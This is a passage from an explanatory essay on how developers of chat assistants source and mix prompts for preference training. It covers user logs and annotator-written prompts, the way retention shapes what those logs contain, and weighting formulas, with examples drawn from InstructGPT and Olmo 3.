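People seemed to change these habits when they switched to a new model. When 246 people moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their first GPT-4 requests differed more in wording from their last GPT-3.5 requests than those last requests did from one another. These people had chosen to switch, so they may have been unusually willing to experiment.

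Hicke and Tomlinson studied 11,905 Bing Copilot users from April to September 2024. To get mostly new users, they excluded anyone who had used the service in the previous three months. They then compared the first and last quarters of each person's active days. Messages became 6 to 10 percent more complex, and task completion rose by at most 2 percent. Changes in the whole population were about three times as large as these individual changes, and differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large.

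The number of different tasks and subjects per Copilot user fell by about 10 to 30 percent between those quarters. In WildChat, requests from users with low and middle activity became more varied, although the researchers could identify users only by IP address. Averages can also hide users who change in opposite directions.

If most people settle into their habits early, then what a log contains depends more on which users arrive and stay than on users gradually learning what not to ask. They would have to learn this in their first few conversations, which is also when disappointed users are likely to leave. It is also hard to tell from a log whether someone gave up on one kind of request or never wanted it.

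### What the developer keeps

Developers choose this step directly, and some ordinary quality rules favor requests that models can already handle. Wang and colleagues dropped every comparison if even one annotator found neither answer valid. A choice between two useless answers provides little information, but if current models fail completely at some kind of request, the rule removes those requests from the data that could help a later model improve.

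Other choices work against the loop. NVIDIA oversampled complex prompts for the same dataset, and Meta had annotators write prompts in areas where Llama 3 was weak. A developer that does this trains on its model's known failures as well as its successes.

### New users and new abilities

Individual users' habits can narrow while overall use widens. Over six months, the share of Copilot conversations in which users asked it to write something rose from 6.1 to 11.6 percent, and the share in which they asked for simple facts fell from 62.4 to 49.2 percent. Hicke and Tomlinson attribute these trends mainly to new users, who behaved differently from earlier ones. Company studies also suggest broader use, with the early gender gap among ChatGPT users closing and the ten most common tasks making up a smaller share of Claude's use.

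Models can also improve at things that are rare in their training. More than 96 percent of InstructGPT's dataset was in English, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that the model could sometimes follow instructions in other languages and reliably answer questions about code. They give examples but no measurements, and note that the model often replied in English to instructions in another language. Still, a model doesn't always serve a group poorly because that group supplied little of the preference data. Pretraining on a broad range of text gives a model abilities that it didn't learn from its users' prompts.

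User traffic can amplify a model's small improvements as well as its small weaknesses, if a new ability attracts new users. For example, if a developer improves a model's Welsh, more Welsh speakers may start using it, and their prompts can help the developer improve its Welsh further.

### Has anyone observed the full loop?

No published study of a chat assistant appears to follow one group from access through retention and training to the next model's performance. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) probably comes closest. It uses 837,989 WildChat conversations from 167,062 users to test whether people and language models reinforce each other's ideas over successive versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It measures the loss of diversity in the concepts people bring up, which it treats as an early sign of lock-in.

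This design can detect a change in diversity between versions, but it can't show that users' prompts caused the change, because OpenAI's training data is not public. It also assumes that WildChat resembles GPT use in general, but Hicke and Tomlinson found that power users are overrepresented there. Finally, it measures the range of ideas people discuss, not which people a model serves well.

Developers could run a better test because they know whom they admitted, who came back, what people asked and which prompts passed filtering. A developer could train two copies of a model, one on all of its usable traffic and the other on traffic with one group's share cut in half, and assign new users to them at random. If more of that group stopped using the second copy, and retraining it on the remaining users' traffic made the loss worse, the developer would have observed the loop. But the developer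 would have to give some people worse service on purpose, which is a reason to keep the test small and stop it early.

### Remedies that act on the loop

Unhappy users often leave without complaining, so a developer can study the conversations they abandon. In Potts and Sudhof's WildChat sample, the most common type of hidden failure was "the walkaway", in which the conversation ends abruptly with no explanation.

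Potts and Sudhof left out conversations that ended in an immediate refusal, as well as explicit and adversarial ones. A developer looking for users it has lost should include the refusals, because people refused at the start may not try again. The developer also has account histories, which WildChat lacks, so it could compare how often Welsh and English speakers return after similar requests. It could then ask a random sample of those who don't return why they left, since some will have got what they needed.

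People who never signed up leave no conversations to study, so the developer has to recruit them. It could pay them to bring tasks from their own work or home life, try the current assistant and judge the answers. This is more useful than asking existing users to imagine what others want. Recruiting through staff or current customers would repeat the waitlist problem, so the developer needs other channels, such as local organizations or a survey company.

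Hashimoto and colleagues propose training with distributionally robust optimization, which ignores examples whose loss is below a threshold and squares the amount by which other losses exceed it. With a threshold of 1, losses of 0.5, 2 and 3 would contribute 0, 1 and 4. This gives more weight to people the model serves badly, without the developer needing to know which group they belong to. In the autocomplete simulation, it raised the minority group's retention from 70 to 85 percent and slightly lowered the majority's.

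Neglected groups and bad data both produce high losses, so the method can't distinguish between them. In preference training, it could give extra weight to careless judgments as well as to Welsh prompts. It also can't help a group that has disappeared from the data, so it works better alongside recruitment than as a replacement for it.

Finally, a developer can hold out whole groups for evaluation. If the developer leaves every Welsh prompt out of one training run and tests the resulting model in Welsh, it learns how well the assistant serves people whose requests the model hasn't trained on. The final model can still train on some of those prompts, as long as the developer keeps a separate set for testing.

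The test set should stay fixed when the traffic changes. Suppose 95 percent of users write in English and 80 percent of them are satisfied, while 5 percent write in Welsh and 40 percent of them are satisfied. Overall satisfaction is 78 percent. If every Welsh speaker leaves, it rises to 80 percent, although the assistant hasn't improved for anyone. A fixed panel that includes Welsh speakers, with results reported separately for each group, would still show that only 40 percent of Welsh speakers are satisfied.

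## How can the two sources be combined?

A developer with both annotators and users can train on prompts from both. The makers of the game LIGHT did this and got better results than with either source alone. The developer then has to decide how much to take from each source at each stage of training.

### InstructGPT's mix, stage by stage

Ouyang and colleagues published the number of training prompts from each source:

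| Stage | Written by annotators | Sent by customers | Customers' share | Human work per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 11% | Write an answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 80% | Rank four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 100% | None |

Timing explains part of the rise, because customers began sending instructions only after annotators' prompts had helped train the first model. Reusing few-shot templates also inflates the annotators' share in the fine-tuning row.

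Using annotator-written prompts first, for fine-tuning, and logged prompts then, for reinforcement learning, also saves money. In fine-tuning, someone has to write an answer to every prompt, so paying for the prompt as well adds relatively little. In reinforcement learning, annotators would only have to supply the prompts, and a log provides those at almost no cost. Logged prompts also come from far more people. Judging by the average number of prompts per customer, about 5,200 customers contributed to the reinforcement learning set, while OpenAI employed about 40 annotators.

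The reward model also has to be accurate on the prompts that reinforcement learning uses, because the policy learns to write whatever scores well on them. OpenAI trained its reward model mostly on customers' prompts, then used it to score answers to more of them. If the reward model had learned only from annotators' prompts, the policy might have exploited its mistakes on unfamiliar requests. Ouyang and colleagues don't report testing other proportions, so their mix worked but may not be the best one.

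### Letting traffic take over

InstructGPT is the best-documented case of a developer replacing annotator-written prompts with real user prompts as traffic grows. This approach suits a product whose users have agreed to have their prompts used for training and already ask for most of what the assistant should do. Capping the number of prompts from each customer, as OpenAI did, keeps a few heavy users from dominating the data.

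A training set drawn only from user traffic has the same gaps as the traffic. InstructGPT, for example, probably accepted false premises because few of its training prompts contained them. Ouyang and colleagues thought that adversarial data collection, in which people deliberately look for prompts the model handles badly, could greatly reduce this problem. Even a developer with plenty of traffic therefore has a reason to pay people to write prompts.

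### Logs for common requests, other prompts for the gaps

NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 is close to this design, with mostly ShareGPT prompts and under 5 percent proprietary ones for business tasks.

*HelpSteer* (2023), which describes an earlier dataset, shows how a developer can find such gaps. The researchers saw weak performance on rewriting, summarization, classification, extraction and answering questions from a supplied text. These tasks were scarce in Open Assistant, perhaps because volunteers didn't enjoy writing prompts that needed a long passage. The researchers then collected new prompts, discarded about 20 percent as unsatisfactory, and kept 10,459, many of them for those five tasks. Open Assistant's prompts came from volunteers, but the same method would work with a log of user traffic.

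Stratified sampling from a large log can fill some gaps in coverage without annotator-written prompts, as it did for HelpSteer3-Preference, but only for requests that at least some users have made. Wang and colleagues also hired specialists to judge the dataset's code, science and multilingual prompts.

In *Olmo 3*, logged prompts are a minority, and models wrote many of the others. These are the prompts in its preference data:

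| Kind of prompt | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 30,248 | 12% |
| Precise instructions | 41,724 | 16% |
| Code | 41,647 | 16% |
| Science | 35,008 | 13% |
| Mathematics | 27,089 | 10% |
| Safety | 26,671 | 10% |
| Conversations extended by models | 10,000 | 4% |
| Other collections | 47,535 | 18% |
| **Total** | **259,922** | |

The true share of logged prompts is slightly higher than 12 percent, because the last group includes UltraFeedback, which took some of its prompts from ShareGPT. WildChat also supplied 302,406 of the 2,152,112 fine-tuning prompts, or 14 percent. Open Assistant's volunteers wrote only 493 of the preference prompts. Some preference pairs matched a large model's answer with a much smaller model's, and a language model judged the rest, so people judged none of the answers.

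The developers chose this mix by experiment. They started with 100,000 examples drawn almost evenly from the available prompts, then tested the effect of removing or adding each subject. They used the results to design nine mixes by hand, which beat the even one on benchmarks. They had decided early to limit WildChat to 35 percent, and a footnote implies that they did so because of what they saw when reading its prompts.

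Scores on AlpacaEval, a test of everyday requests, rose until training used about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, then leveled off or fell as more data was added. When the useful amount of data is limited, adding one prompt means leaving out another, so the sources can't be combined simply by keeping everything.

A developer with very little traffic can use it mainly for testing. Dou and colleagues took most prompts for their POLAR reward models from two public collections, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Real users' queries made up what they call a small subset of the 150,000 examples that people ranked and a similarly small part of the 1.25 million prompts for reinforcement learning, though they don't give exact proportions. They also built a test from users' queries and removed any overlap with the training data.

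When logged prompts are scarce, they may be better used to test a reward model than to train it. Three thousand of them would be only 2 percent of POLAR's ranked examples, but they would be enough to measure a reward model's accuracy to within about a percentage point. The POLAR experiments don't show whether the users' queries improved training, because the researchers never varied the share of those queries.

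### Rewriting and extending logged requests

Annotators could also start from a logged request and change it. If a user pasted in a cover letter and wrote "Can you fix this?", an annotator might write one version that asks only for spelling corrections and another that asks for a more persuasive letter. The annotator would then know what each version meant when judging the answers. Annotators could replace names, add a follow-up question or make an easy request harder.

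Having annotators rewrite logged requests suits logs whose requests are too vague to judge, too private to keep or too short to provide long conversations. The main drawback is that annotators remove the vagueness an assistant faces in practice, so the developer should keep some of the originals. The developer also still needs permission, because the new prompt comes from something a user wrote.

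No published preference dataset appears to have used annotators this way on a large scale, but models have done similar work. *Olmo 3* extended 10,000 existing prompts into longer conversations, only some of which would have begun with a real user's request. For half of them, a model added follow-up requests. For the other half, a model wrote related questions or paraphrases of the original prompt and placed them, with answers, before it.

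### Using logs only to guide annotators

A developer can count what users ask for without training on their words. If 12 percent of a law firm's requests are for contract summaries, the developer can have annotators write 12 percent of their prompts as requests to summarize invented contracts. This suits business customers who won't allow training on their documents but will allow a count by topic.

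The closest documented case is InstructGPT's user-based prompts, which drew on waitlist applications. A log of user traffic should be a better guide than the applications because it records what people actually asked for.

Developers without logs can use published usage figures, such as OpenAI's for ChatGPT, to decide how many prompts of each type to commission. A developer who expects similar users and commissions 10,000 prompts could ask for 2,800 on writing and 400 on programming. But the annotators would still have to imagine the individual requests.

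### Weighting the prompts a developer already has

When the shares are wrong, a developer can give some prompts more weight instead of collecting new ones. If $d_k$ is a task's share of actual use and $p_k$ is its share of the training data, the weight for each of its prompts is

$$w_k = \frac{d_k}{p_k}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \sum_k p_k\, w_k\, \mathcal{L}_k = \sum_k d_k\, \mathcal{L}_k$$

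The weighted loss is then the average loss on the mix that users actually send.

Suppose summarization is 40 percent of use but only 100 of 1,000 training prompts. Each summarization prompt gets a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4, and each of the other 900 gets 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.67. A careless judgment about a summary now counts six times as much as one about anything else. The effective sample size measures the cost of this imbalance:

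$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{(100 \times 4 + 900 \times 0.67)^2}{100 \times 4^2 + 900 \times 0.67^2} \approx \frac{1{,}000^2}{2{,}000} = 500$$

The weighted average is about as precise as an average over 500 equally weighted prompts, assuming that the losses vary by similar amounts in both groups. The developer has the right mix but half the effective data. It could also reach 40 percent by discarding prompts or collecting more:

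| Method (invented figures) | Summarization prompts | Other prompts | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard 750 other prompts | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| Weight the existing prompts | 100 | 900 | 500 |
| Collect 500 more summarization prompts | 600 | 900 | 1,500 |

Weighting is better than discarding data and costs no extra money, so it makes sense for moderate mismatches. It works badly when a task is very rare in the data. If only 10 of 1,000 prompts were for summarization, each would need a weight of 40, and the effective sample size would fall to about 61.

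If there are no summarization prompts, weighting can't help. The formula would divide 0.4 by zero, and any other weight would have no examples to apply to. Summaries would contribute nothing to the training loss, even though they make up 40 percent of use. Someone would have to supply summarization prompts, or the developer would have to rely on what the model learned from other tasks.

That reliance can have unexpected results. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) searched about 260,000 of Olmo 3's preference pairs for requests for advice on 26 product categories. The brand the trained model favored appeared first in only three preferred answers and one rejected answer, so the data provided almost no direct training on which brands to favor.

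Preference training also changed the model's choices on everyday subjects. When asked to choose a sauce, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 picked pesto 5 percent of the time before any fine-tuning, 27 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 67 percent after preference training. Ketchup fell from 72 percent before fine-tuning to 6 percent after preference training. The search can't rule out indirect associations elsewhere in the data, but leaving a subject out of the preference prompts doesn't keep the model's behavior on it fixed.

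The developer can choose prompts more freely for reinforcement learning, because they need no human judgments. For example, it can draw 40 percent of them from summarization requests in its log, even if the annotators compared few summaries. But if the reward model was trained on only 10 comparisons of summaries, its scores for the new ones may be unreliable.

### Should the mix match current use?

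This arithmetic applies only if the developer wants to match what people ask for now. Matching makes sense because comparisons are limited, and those used on requests that nobody sends may help no one. It also discourages the developer from favoring tasks that are easy to score, as happened with the academic collections FLAN and T0.

*Olmo 3* reports an experiment that supports using real requests. The developers fine-tuned the previous model, OLMo 2, on a base mix of 100,000 examples and on versions of that mix with one source added. Adding WildChat raised the AlpacaEval score from 5.8 to 19.2. None of the seven other additions, which included code, mathematics and science, raised it above 6.8. WildChat also gave the highest average over eight benchmarks, 30.9 compared with 29.0 for the base mix. The WildChat examples came with their own answers, so the gains may not be due entirely to the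 prompts.

The best argument against matching is that the most common requests are not always the most important. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 asks whether two medicines are safe together, and a bad answer does 1,000 times as much harm as a bad answer to an ordinary request. If every kind of request fails equally often, these prompts account for about half of the expected harm. But a matched set of 10,000 comparisons would contain only about 10 of them. Giving those 10 half the total weight would reduce the effective sample size to about 40, so the developer would need to commission more prompts of this kind.

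The value of such prompts may not show up in benchmark scores. When OLMo 2's developers added safety data to the base mix, the average score across eight benchmarks fell from 29.0 to 27.0. None of the eight measured safety, so a developer who chose data by that average would have left the safety data out.

Common requests may also be ones the model already handles well, in which case more of them teach it little. Meta had annotators write harder prompts for Llama 3 where the model was weak, and Liu and colleagues automated a similar idea for reward models. They tested their reward model on comparisons that people had checked, and used its errors to decide which new pairs to take from a public pool. If the model gave the correct choice a probability $p$, the number of similar pairs they retrieved was

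$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The brackets mean rounding up. A mistake added eight similar pairs, a correct choice made with 60 percent confidence added four, and a correct choice made with 90 percent confidence added one. Language models then labeled the new pairs, using human judgments of similar cases as examples.

The full collection didn't resemble ordinary chatbot use. Over 99 percent of its 40 million pairs had prompts or answers written by models, and 33 percent of the prompts were about code, while 4 percent were creative writing. Even so, a reward model trained on 26 million of the pairs correctly predicted 77.3 percent of Chatbot Arena visitors' votes, compared with 59.2 to 64.2 percent for eight earlier models. The collection's size probably helped, and the mismatch may have mattered less in this test because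 the Arena's visitors are more technical than most chatbot users.

Current traffic also can't include requests that depend on abilities the model doesn't have yet. A mix matched to GPT-3's traffic would have contained few instructions, making it a poor basis for InstructGPT. Wang and colleagues make a similar argument about programming, where people have moved from short snippets to complex debugging as models improved. They conclude that preference data needs a wide range of difficult tasks to remain useful.

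*Olmo 3* prepared in this way for a new use, calling outside tools such as a search engine. OLMo 2 couldn't call tools, so its conversations could not have supplied working examples. The developers added 227,579 tool-use examples to Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, about 11 percent of the total. In most of them, models wrote the user's request, the tool's replies and the assistant's messages. A smaller set, for web search, combined benchmark questions with real queries that users had agreed to release. The finished 7-billion-parameter model answered 79.2 percent of a set of factual questions correctly with search tools and 3.3 percent without them.

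Supporters of matching can reply that developers may guess wrong about future uses, and that somebody has to choose figures such as the 1,000 in the medicine example. Those are good reasons to test every model on a matched sample of recent traffic, but weaker reasons to train on the same mix. A developer can start from its traffic and set a minimum number of prompts for each high-stakes request and each planned ability. If the additions lower the score on the matched sample, the developer can see how much worse the model has become for ordinary users and decide whether the protection or the new ability justifies the loss.
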